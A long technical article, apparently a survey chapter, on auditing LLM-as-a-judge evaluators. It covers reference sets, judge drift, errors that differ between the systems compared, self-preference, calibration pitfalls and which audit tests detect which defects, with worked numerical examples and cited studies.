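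A reference set should include extra borderline items if the judge makes pass-or-fail decisions. The two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions in the reference set and 33% in the pool. One likely reason is that half of the reference items were clearly sound or clearly flawed, so a moderate shift in score didn't move them across the pass mark.

The auditor should choose a fixed number of items from each quality level. When Zhang and Yang drew eight items at random from their set, 62% of the draws could not be used to compare sound items with flawed ones. About 24 deliberately chosen items were enough to reproduce the full audit's diagnosis for judges that still worked well, but results near a threshold needed a larger check.

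The number of items also depends on the smallest shift that matters. If the same items go to both versions, the changes in their scores have a standard deviation *σ*, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of *δ* at the 5% level, it needs roughly

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With *σ* at 50 points, detecting a shift of 20 points takes about 50 items, and detecting a shift of 10 takes about 200. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. This formula is for one planned comparison, so a team that checks after every item needs a method such as Li's.

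A single set covering all topics can still hide a change that affects only one of them. If a new version of the judge becomes harsher only on code, and code makes up a tenth of the set, a 0.20 drop in the mean code score lowers the overall mean by only 0.02. Using a separate set for each topic solves this but requires more labels.

### Secrecy and renewal

Reference items should stay private. A new model may have read public items in training, perhaps with their scores, in which case its behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it will judge unfamiliar outputs. Zhang and Yang asked models to identify the paper behind each proposal, and the newer Qwen named 29% correctly, compared with 12% for the older one. The shift between versions was also slightly larger for recognised proposals, but these were older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause.

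Sunkavalli gave judges the first 150 words of public essays and checked whether they could continue the text from memory. No judge reproduced enough to raise suspicion, but this check detects only near-verbatim memorization. The team should also avoid tuning the judge's prompt on the reference items, as with other test labels.

Even a secret set goes out of date. If the team's idea of a good answer changes, a judge that follows the new standard will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted. People then need to relabel the items. Frozen items also can't show errors that arise only on new kinds of output. Outputs may be new because the incoming cases have changed, as *PromptOps* (2026) describes, or because newer models write differently. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most fine-tuned judges had difficulty with newer models' outputs.

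New human labels fill this gap. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service whose judge checks short explanations of why a member might like a title. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newly added titles. The team investigates when the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. It applies this rule separately to new titles, where problems are likely to appear first. It also adds the labelled examples to its benchmark.

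The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the alarm has not yet been tested on a real failure. The weekly reading still turned up explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing. Agreement figures would not have revealed this fault in the rubric.

Fresh samples can't replace the frozen set, because their average score changes with the product. When a team replaces frozen items, it should score the old and new sets with the same version of the judge before retiring the old set. Otherwise a difference between the sets could look like a change in the judge. Postponing this step is risky because a provider may withdraw the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study and found out when a routine check with 12 fixed essays returned only refused requests.

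## Judge errors that differ between the systems compared

Frozen reference items can show that a judge has not changed, but an unchanged judge can still rank the wrong system first, for example because one system's failures look more convincing than the other's.

### How unequal errors distort a comparison

Suppose an agent's old version solves 50% of its tasks and the new version solves 52%. On the old version, the judge passes 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its Youden index *J* is 0.60 and it passes 50.0% of outputs overall. If its error rates were the same on the new version, the measured gain would shrink from 2 points to 1.2.

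Now suppose the new version's failures look more convincing, and the judge accepts 28.3% of them. It then passes 55.2% of the new outputs, so the gain appears to be 5.2 points. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li splits the error in such a comparison into two parts:

$$e = d - (1-J)\,D.$$

Here *D* is the true difference, *e* is the judged difference minus the true one, and *J* is the judge's Youden index on the old version. The differential part, *d*, comes from the change in the judge's error rates:

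$$d = p\,\Delta\text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\,\Delta\text{false-acceptance rate},$$

where *p* is the new version's true success rate. In the example, *d* is 0.48 × 0.083 = 0.04 and *D* is 0.02, so *e* is 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.032.

The judged difference is *d* + *JD*, so it has the wrong sign when *d* has the opposite sign to *JD* and is larger in magnitude. In the example, *JD* is only 0.012. If the judge accepted 17% of the new version's failures instead of 20%, the old version would come out slightly ahead. Close comparisons are therefore the easiest to reverse. Adding tasks doesn't help because, as Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, it only makes the biased estimate more precise.

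A judge with high overall accuracy can still have this defect. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, then varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer combining fixed rules with an LLM judge flagged answers for unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Those rates are based on few answers, and a test did not establish that they differed.

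Crayton found clearer evidence in a larger sample of 300 combinations of model and question, for which the reference rater labeled the answers under each prompt. A prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference rater. The 95% interval for this gap was 1.3 to 12.8 points. The reference rater was itself a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two automatic graders.

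### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured the defect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real software issues and each project's own tests decide whether the fix works. The study used 35 public submissions that ran different models and settings on the same basic agent software. Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions before collecting the main verdicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol then judged the agents' code changes on 250 issues without seeing the test results.

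Of the 60 comparisons (three judges, 20 pairs each), 32 had a detectable differential component. In simulations of a judge whose errors depended only on the task and on whether the fix worked, about 1% of comparisons did.

On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. Li later found the same trend in eight submissions that used other agent software, but they were tested on the same 250 issues.

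Because of this trend, the judges overstated the new version's advantage by an average of 2.8 points. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its measured success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both with intervals that excluded zero. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests did not establish. In three others, the judge missed an improvement that the tests did establish.

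No judge confidently reversed a difference the tests had established, and all three ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order. A judge can therefore produce a reasonable leaderboard and still mislead a team choosing between two similar versions.

The tests are an imperfect standard. GPT-5.5, which could see the maintainers' fix, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of solutions that failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. It did not dispute results more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend, but no human reviewer has checked the labels yet.

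Li's customer-service comparison did contain a confident reversal. GPT-6 Sol, the judge that reversed the nine-point gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's favour, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better on retail tasks. The policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

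The judge had to decide whether the agent had followed the policy, while the benchmark checked only the final state of the database. GPT-6 Sol may have been right by the policy's standard. A team has to decide which standard it wants before it can call such a difference an error.

It is hard to predict which outputs will mislead a judge. When other agents had solved a task, judges accepted failures on it more often in data on web agents, but less often on the coding tasks. Li also tested whether an agent's closing message persuades judges to accept bad code. Adding the message changed false acceptance by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

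A safety judge's accuracy can also depend on which model produced the output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on harmful content with human labels for outputs from four models. In sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, one judge was right on 45% of a group of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B but on 58% of the corresponding group from Gemma-27-B. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the output, and outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

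With equal numbers of both classes, *J* is twice the accuracy minus one, so it was −0.10 for the Llama outputs and 0.16 for the Gemma outputs. A negative *J* means the share of outputs the judge flags as harmful falls as the true share rises. The gap between the two groups is weak evidence by itself, because they averaged only about 140 outputs each and were chosen to illustrate a contrast. People labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Those are easy to judge, so these accuracy figures probably understate how well the judges do on ordinary outputs.

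### Why reusing a correction can make the error larger

A team with labels for the old version may want to reuse them. It estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the old outputs and puts them into the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the new version's score. Li calls this transported calibration and proves that it leaves an error of

$$e_{\text{transported}} = \frac{d}{J}.$$

The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies the differential part. In the earlier example, it turns the new version's judged rate of 55.2% into (0.552 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 58.7%, although the true rate is 52%. The error in the comparison grows from 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points. With the same *J* and *d*, the correction would help only if the new version were at least 27 points better or at least 7 points worse than the old one.

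On the coding agents, transported calibration raised the average size of the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Noise in the estimated error rates, which the formula also divides by *J*, accounts for only part of the increase. In simulations of a judge with no differential error, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The judges were also weak on this task, with median Youden indices (*J*) between 0.19 and 0.38, and a better judge would magnify the error less.

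Using one calibration of the judge for two models carries the same risk. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
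|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than at grading Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Shared calibration strengthened the wrong conclusion. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction of the gap between the systems right, and it overstated the gap's size.

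Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, Δ*J*, with an interval. A clear difference rules out shared calibration, but a difference near zero doesn't show that shared calibration is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the interval for Δ*J* included zero for both judges. Shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

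A judge can have the same Youden index (*J*) on two systems even if it is lenient on one and harsh on the other, so an auditor should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately between the systems.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours answers from its own model beyond what their quality justifies. If that model is one of the systems under comparison, self-preference is a system-dependent error.

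To measure a judge's bias toward its own model's answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts trusted reference judgments from the judge's scores for those answers. Counting how often the judge prefers them doesn't measure this bias, because they may be better. An auditor without trusted references can have different judges score the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers computed

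$$\text{rank bias} = \text{mean rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}.$$

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows four of them.

| Judge | Comparisons its own answer won | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 places |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 places |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 places |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 places |

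The win rate would make Claude Opus 5 look the most biased and the Qwen models unbiased. But the other judges also ranked Claude's answers highly, at about 2.0 on average, so its rank bias could not exceed about one place. Its rank bias of 0.97 is close to that limit, so the table can't show whether Claude favours itself less than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Rank bias shows that a judge differs from the others, but not which judge is right. The physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete. A judge might also favour its own answers because it gives higher scores to their style, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. The cause matters little when comparing systems, because the score is distorted either way.

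Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to families of models in *Who Judges Matters*. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured how good the family's answers were (correlation 0.95). This simple measure gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi a bias of −0.4. When the researchers held the answering family fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families studied ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the answers did not reduce the bias.

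Another design holds the correctness of the answer fixed and changes its author. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the judge's own model had answered wrongly or less well than a competitor. They measured how often the judge still chose its own answer, then replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the competitor. A judge that guesses would choose the worse answer about half of the time in both cases, so without the second measurement its guessing would look like self-preference.

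Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained after this control. On one set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell from 32.9% to −4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. These are older models, and more of the bias tended to remain in the larger ones, so the 10.4% average may not apply to current judges.

Other studies also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after controlling for quality, while *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family. In Li's data on web agents, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. An auditor therefore can't tell from the models'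 names whether a judge will show self-preference.

Hiding who wrote each answer is sensible but doesn't eliminate the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models choose story elements from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once they controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly constant scores. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it. In Ansari and colleagues' study, however, judges showed the bias even though the answers were anonymous, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places.

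### The paired audit

The direct test for system-dependent error uses fresh labels on the current outputs of both systems, paired by task:

1. Draw tasks at random from the evaluation.
2. Label both systems' outputs on each task, by running tests or by asking blinded raters.
3. For each task, subtract the old system's label from the new system's, and do the same with the judge's verdicts.
4. Average the gap between the judged and labelled differences. This estimates *e*, and its interval shows whether the judge distorts the comparison.
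5. Compute sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

Pairing by task keeps differences between tasks from being mistaken for differences between the systems. It also provides a test for unequal false acceptance. Suppose that, among the tasks both systems failed, there were 12 where the judge accepted the new system's output but not the old system's, and 3 where it did the reverse. If the judge were equally likely to accept either system's failures, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 3.5% of the time in 15 such cases.

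The labels also give an estimate of the true difference that remains valid when the judge's errors are unequal. PPI++ combines them with the judge's verdicts on all tasks:

$$\hat{D} = \bar{D}_{\text{labelled}} + w\,(\bar{Z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where *D̄* is the average labelled difference, *Z̄* is the average judged difference and *w* is the weight on the judge. Suppose that on 80 labelled tasks the new system leads by 2.5 points according to the labels and by 7.5 according to the judge, and that the judge puts its lead at 5.0 points over the whole evaluation. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 2.5 + 0.2 × (5.0 − 7.5) = 2.0 points. The judge's bias affects both *Z̄* terms equally on average, so it cancels.

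With 80 labelled tasks per pair of coding agents, the labels alone gave a 95% interval that was 14.9 points wide on average. PPI++ narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference in about 94% of simulated audits, while intervals based only on the judge contained it in 80% of comparisons. When the judge's weight was fixed at 1, its noise widened the PPI++ interval to 19.8 points.

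The judge saves so few labels because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they differ show which version is better, and the judge's verdicts predicted those differences poorly, with a median correlation of 0.21 between the judged and true differences.

Detecting a small difference between systems takes a large audit. Suppose two versions differ on 25% of tasks and one is truly 5 points better. By Li's formula, an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level on future tasks takes about 778 labelled pairs without a judge, or 613 with a judge whose verdicts correlate at 0.46 with the true differences. PPI++ intervals also tend to be too narrow when an audit has fewer than about 40 tasks.

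Estimating the judge's error rates for each system from a small separate sample is a poor substitute for labelling the compared cases directly. Crayton used 48 labelled answers per prompt, and the corrected difference between two prompts had an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points. Labelling the 300 matched cases took many more labels but measured the difference directly, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8 points.

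Each new release needs its own audit. Schultzberg warns that a team that stops measuring real outcomes for changes that score well will not notice when the scores stop predicting those outcomes. The team can keep checking by auditing a random share of these high-scoring changes.

A paired audit can still mislead if the labelling errors favour one system. Suppose two versions each fail half of their tasks, and raters mistakenly pass 10% of the new version's failures but only 5% of the old one's. The labels then show a false 2.5-point gain, which more labels from the same raters would not remove.

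## Which test detects which defect

Labels that favour one system can mislead even a paired audit, and every other test has gaps too. The table below sets the nine classes of defect against eight tests, using three marks:

- *Detects* means that a large enough sample of ordinary items reveals the defect.
- *If sampled* means that the test detects the defect only if the sample contains the right cases. For a preference for length, those are long answers that are worse than short ones.
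- *Cannot* means that a judge can have the defect and still get the same result as a sound judge, however many items the auditor uses. The words after the mark name what the test holds fixed or leaves out.

"Human labels" here means a single comparison with human labels that pools the outputs of all systems. The "frozen items" test detects only changes since the items were first scored. In the "second judge" column, the sample is the panel of judges, which must include at least one judge without the defect.

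| Defect | Input checks | Repeats | Order swap | Known answers | Human labels | Second judge | Frozen items | Paired audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable verdicts | Cannot: judge not run | Detects | Detects | If sampled | Detects | Detects | Cannot: same in baseline | Detects |
| Order effect | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: same order | Detects | If sampled | If sampled | If sampled | Cannot: same in baseline | If sampled |
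| Surface preference | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: same text | Cannot: same two texts | If sampled | If sampled | If sampled | Cannot: same in baseline | If sampled |
| Insensitivity | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: same text | Cannot: same two texts | If sampled | If sampled | If sampled | Cannot: same in baseline | If sampled |
| Wrong standard | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: same text | Cannot: same two texts | If sampled | Detects | If sampled | Cannot: same in baseline | Detects |
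| Judge drift | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: one date | Cannot: one date | Cannot: one date | Cannot: one date | Cannot: one date | Detects | Cannot: one date |
| System-dependent error | Cannot: judge not run | Cannot: same text | Cannot: same two texts | Cannot: one author | Cannot: systems pooled | If sampled | Cannot: old outputs only | Detects |
| Input or recording fault | Detects | Cannot: same software | Cannot: same software | If sampled | If sampled | Cannot: same packet | Cannot: same in baseline | If sampled |
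| Faulty reference labels | Cannot: labels not used | Cannot: labels not used | Cannot: labels not used | If sampled | Cannot: labels taken as true | Cannot: labels not used | Cannot: same labels | Cannot: labels taken as true |

Frozen items can't detect a defect that was there from the start. A judge that has always been too lenient shows no change.

Of these tests, only the one that uses items with known answers can expose faulty reference labels, and only if the raters label those items too. *EngTrace* tested its experts this way. In each of five branches of engineering, three experts reviewed 30 problem templates mixed with four that contained a planted error, such as a wrong constant or a flipped sign. All fifteen experts rejected all four, which is good evidence that they notice these kinds of errors.

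A test marked "cannot" may still give an odd result by chance. When Xia and colleagues' software dropped the tool calls, hindsight appeared to help Claude Opus 5 find 13 more errors, while the change for the other four judges ranged from −1 to 5. Comparing the judges would have revealed this disagreement, but not that missing tool calls caused it, and two judges that both abstained on blank steps would have agreed.

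### Four imagined judges

Suppose systems X and Y each produce 100 answers, 50 good and 50 bad. In each system, 45 of the good answers and 5 of the bad ones are long. The human labels are all correct, and the auditor requires a judge to agree with at least 90% of them. Four judges each have one defect and never vary from run to run:

- The *length judge* passes long answers and fails short ones. Given two answers, it prefers the longer.
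- The *constant judge* passes everything and calls every pair a tie.
- The *partial judge* is right about everything except Y's bad answers, of which it passes 20 out of 50.
- The *updated judge* is always right until an update, after which it fails a quarter of the good answers.

The auditor runs every test before the update, then scores 40 frozen items (half of them good) again afterwards. Bold marks a failure.

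| Test | Length judge | Constant judge | Partial judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks: faults found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats: verdicts changed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Order swap: verdicts changed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical copies: winner named | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Padding: longer copy preferred | **100%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted errors of equal length: caught | **0%** | **0%** | 100% | 100% |
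| Human labels: agreement | 90% | **50%** | 90% | 100% |
| Second judge with the same defect: agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen items: verdicts changed | 0% | 0% | 0% | **12.5%** |
| Paired audit: false lead for Y | 0 points | 0 points | **20 points** | 0 points |
| Paired audit: Youden index on X and Y | 0.8, 0.8 | **0, 0** | **1.0, 0.6** | 1.0, 1.0 |

All four judges pass the input checks and the repeat, swap and identical-copy tests. They also agree perfectly with a second judge that shares their defect. Comparing them with a second judge that was always right would give the same figures as comparing them with the human labels.

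The length judge fails only the tests with edited answers, the partial judge fails only the paired audit, and the updated judge fails only on the frozen items. Catching all four judges therefore takes at least three tests. Planted errors, the paired audit and the frozen items are enough, because planted errors catch both the length judge and the constant judge.

The length judge's result depends on how the auditor plants the errors. If the auditor planted them by deleting enough sentences to make long answers short, the length judge would fail every altered answer and look highly sensitive to errors.

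Its 90% agreement with the labels is realistic. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated pairs of outputs that were meant to differ in quality, and in the original pairs the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Human annotators preferred the better output only 66.9% of the time, so a program that always picked the output with more words would have done better than they did. *JudgmentBench* later reversed which output was longer, which adds pairs in which the better output is shorter, although rewriting an output to a target length may also change its quality.

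The length judge would do no better than chance on JudgeBench. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the longer answer is correct in 49.7% of the pairs whose lengths clearly differ. An auditor can compute this share for any set of labels before running a judge.

A judge can also have one of these defects without another. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the judge GPT-6 Luna leaned towards the answer it read first. But when the researchers compared answers written in the same two styles, it slightly preferred the shorter one. A test for length preference would not have detected its order effect.

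### No self-preference, but most errors accepted

During its development, *EngTrace* tried a panel of three judges that did well on one test and terribly on another. The panel (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) checked the steps of engineering solutions, some of which came from models in the same families as the judges. To look for self-preference, the researchers recomputed each of these models' scores without the judge from its own family. The scores moved by at most 0.006, no more than when they removed one of the other judges.

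Fifteen engineers also labelled every step. By their labels, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it read, excluding those in solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. The self-preference test compares the judges with each other, so it can't detect leniency that all three share. That leniency may also have hidden some self-preference, since a judge that accepts nearly every incorrect step has little room to be more lenient towards solutions from its own model family.

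Using judges from other families did not solve the problem. A panel of three outside judges gave almost the same step-matching score as two of the original judges (0.378 and 0.379).

Judges looked better when tested on planted errors than when compared with the labels. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 read single steps, each caught 43 of 60 one-digit slips and raised no false alarms on 120 untouched steps. But GPT-5 caught only 20 of 60 misstated rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught only 8, so an auditor who planted only slips would have greatly overrated both judges. These rates aren't directly comparable with the panel's, because the panel read only steps that a program had failed to match with the reference solution.

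The finished benchmark relies much less on judges. A program searches each solution for the known intermediate values. A judge from an outside model family, given the correct values, assesses only the ones the program can't find.

### Whether one test can be enough

No test in the table detects all nine classes of defect. A paired audit, which compares the judge with labels separately for each system, comes closest and can detect seven, three of them on ordinary items. A test against known answers can also detect seven, but it detects each one only if the sample contains the right cases. A comparison with human labels that pools the systems can detect six.

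Both label comparisons miss judge drift because each measures the judge on only one date. Repeating them with new labels every month would show whether accuracy had fallen, but a drop could come from a change in the judge or from outputs that had become harder to grade.

The pooled comparison also misses system-dependent error. The partial judge makes 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts, the same number as the length judge, but the length judge's mistakes fall equally on both systems. This difference appears only when the labels are separated by system.

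Both comparisons miss faulty labels because they use the labels as the standard of correctness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, in medicine, the answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, and answers that ranked higher by preference tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. An auditor who used those preferences as safety labels could approve a judge that favours length, and adding more labels of the same kind would increase the auditor's confidence without correcting the error.

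Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictors raise the same concern about the human votes in MT-Bench.

### Detecting a defect and diagnosing it

Detecting a defect is reason enough to stop trusting a judge, but repairing the judge requires knowing the cause, which a failed label comparison doesn't identify. For example, if a judge's verdicts match the human labels on 80 of 100 pairs, any of the causes in this table could produce that result.

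| Cause | Two runs disagree | Verdicts changed by a swap | What identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong | 32% | 32% | Repeats in the same order |
| The judge picks the first answer in 40 pairs, half of which have the better answer first | 0% | 40% | Order swap |
| The judge picks the longer answer, which is better in 80 pairs | 0% | 0% | Padding |
| The judge errs on 20 pairs because the deciding text is missing | 0% | 0% | Comparison with the source records |
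| The judge is always right, but 20 labels are wrong | 0% | 0% | Re-grading with better evidence |

The right fix depends on the cause. A majority vote over several runs helps only with random errors. Combining the judge's verdicts from both answer orders removes the bias towards the first answer, but not the preference for length. Replacing the judge with a better model would not help with the defects in the last two rows.

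Some failures come from the parser. In one run of 612 requests, Usami and colleagues' parser rejected 211 responses because the judge had wrapped its verdict in code-block markers. It rejected 188 of 306 responses with the neutral prompt wording and 23 of 306 with the strict wording. If an auditor counted the rejected responses as wrong, even a perfect judge would score 39% with the neutral wording and 92% with the strict one. The gap would look like an effect of the prompt on the judge's accuracy.

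Length bias and self-preference can also interact. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer to a physician's question ranked 1.31 places higher, on average, for each doubling of its length. Judges favoured their own answers to these questions less when the answers were longer than usual, but in medical conversations they favoured longer answers of their own more. So if a judge ranks its own model's long answers too highly, an auditor can't assume how much of the effect comes from length, and should compare answers of similar length from different models.

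A paired audit can detect a distorted comparison without showing that the judge treats the systems differently. Jiapeng Li proves that the distortion can come from the tasks alone. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a new version solves 10 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one solved, so it is 2 points better. The judge has the same error rates for both versions on any given task, but its Youden index is 0.2 on the tasks gained and 0.6 on the tasks lost. The expected difference between its two pass rates is

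$$\frac{10 \times 0.2 - 8 \times 0.6}{100} = -0.028,$$

so the better version appears 2.8 points worse. Hiding which version wrote each output would not help, because the judge isn't reacting to the author. Giving it reference solutions for the tasks it finds hard to grade might.

Monitoring can also raise an alarm but identify the wrong cause. In Yitao Li's simulations with an artificially harsher judge and too few frozen items, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream of chatbot answers, but it usually identified the product as the cause instead of the judge.

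### The smallest sets of tests

To choose tests, an auditor can cross out the defects in the first table that don't apply to the evaluation, then pick tests that together detect all the remaining ones.

Three tests can cover all nine rows if entries marked "if sampled" count as coverage. The set must include frozen items, the only test that detects drift, and known answers, the only test that exposes faulty labels. Neither detects system-dependent error, so the third must be a paired audit or a second judge. This set takes few resources but depends heavily on whether the auditor thought of the right cases.

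A safer rule is to require a "detects" rating in every row where at least one test has it. This makes input checks and the order swap necessary, and only a paired audit meets the rule for system-dependent error. With known answers and frozen items, that makes five tests. The next table applies this rule to three common uses.

| Use | Defects that don't apply | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| One-off pairwise comparison of two systems | Judge drift | Input checks, order swap, known answers, paired audit |
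| Pointwise safety grader, used once on one system | Order effect, judge drift, system-dependent error | Input checks, known answers, human labels |
| Continuously monitored product with pointwise scores | Order effect | Input checks, known answers, frozen items, paired audit |

Removing any test from one of these sets leaves at least one defect without the required coverage. In the safety grader's set, for example, only the input checks are sure to detect missing text, only the known answers can detect careless raters, and only the human labels are sure to detect that the grader is too lenient.

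Drift matters even in a one-off comparison if the judge changes partway through the grading. Suppose an evaluator runs the judge on all of system X's outputs on Monday and all of system Y's on Friday. If the judge is updated on Wednesday, the evaluator could mistake the effect of the update for a difference between the systems. Judging both systems' outputs in a random order spreads the effect of an update over both.

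The safety grader's set is the smallest because its use is narrow. If the grader also compares two models, the auditor should replace the pooled labels with a paired audit. If the grader stays in service, the auditor should add frozen items. In either case, the raters must label harm, since preference labels may measure something else.

Each new version of the monitored product counts as a new system and needs its own paired audit. A product that uses pairwise judging also needs the order swap, which makes all five tests necessary.

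None of these sets includes repeats, because other tests also detect unstable verdicts. Repeats are still worth running because they take little effort and help with diagnosis.

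## Designing an audit from several tests

An audit should start from the decision that the judge will support, because the decision determines how large an error the team can accept. Suppose a team will release a chatbot only if it answers at least 80% of questions correctly, and it expects the judge to report about 84%. Only an error of more than 4 points could reverse the decision. Estimating the pass rate to within 4 points from human labels alone takes about 384 labels. If the team expected 81%, it would need a margin of 1 point and about 6,150 labels.

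The seriousness of each kind of error also matters. Usami and colleagues multiply the rate of each kind by a penalty and add the results. For Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the strict wording replaced many wrong choices with ties. If a wrong choice or an unreadable verdict has a penalty of 1 and a tie has a penalty of *t*, the total for its 204 comparisons is 35 + *t* with the neutral wording and 17 + 67*t* with the strict one. The strict wording has the lower total when *t* is below 0.27. A team that can cheaply send ties to a person might therefore prefer the strict wording, even though it missed the usefulness gate.

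### The order of work

Repairing a judge changes it, so earlier test results no longer apply. The auditor should begin with the tests that take little work and most often lead to repairs.

| Step | Usual response to a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs and parsing | Repair the software and start again |
| 2. Identical copies and repeats | Repair the prompt or settings, or combine several runs |
| 3. Order swap | Correct by averaging both orders; withhold the judge if it mostly follows the slot |
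| 4. Edits with known answers | Restrict the judge to the cases it handles; withhold it if it misses most errors |
| 5. Human labels | Correct the pass rate or the cut-off; withhold the judge if its Youden index is near zero |
| 6. Frozen items and paired labels, for continued use | Stop comparing old and new scores until a new audit |

Repeats come before swaps because they measure the judge's noise, which the auditor needs to know to interpret a swap. Edits come before human labels because the edit results can show which kinds of output need extra labels. Labels on the systems' outputs remain valid after a repair, since they don't depend on the judge. But test labels that guided a repair can't also test the repaired judge, so a late repair requires more new labeling than an early one.

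*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses a similar order. Its six stages are defining the measurement, auditing the raw scores, comparing judges, testing for bias, testing whether decisions are robust, and comparing the judge with experts. The middle four stages narrow the candidates so that experts spend their time on the most promising ones, but the paper says these stages do not establish accuracy.

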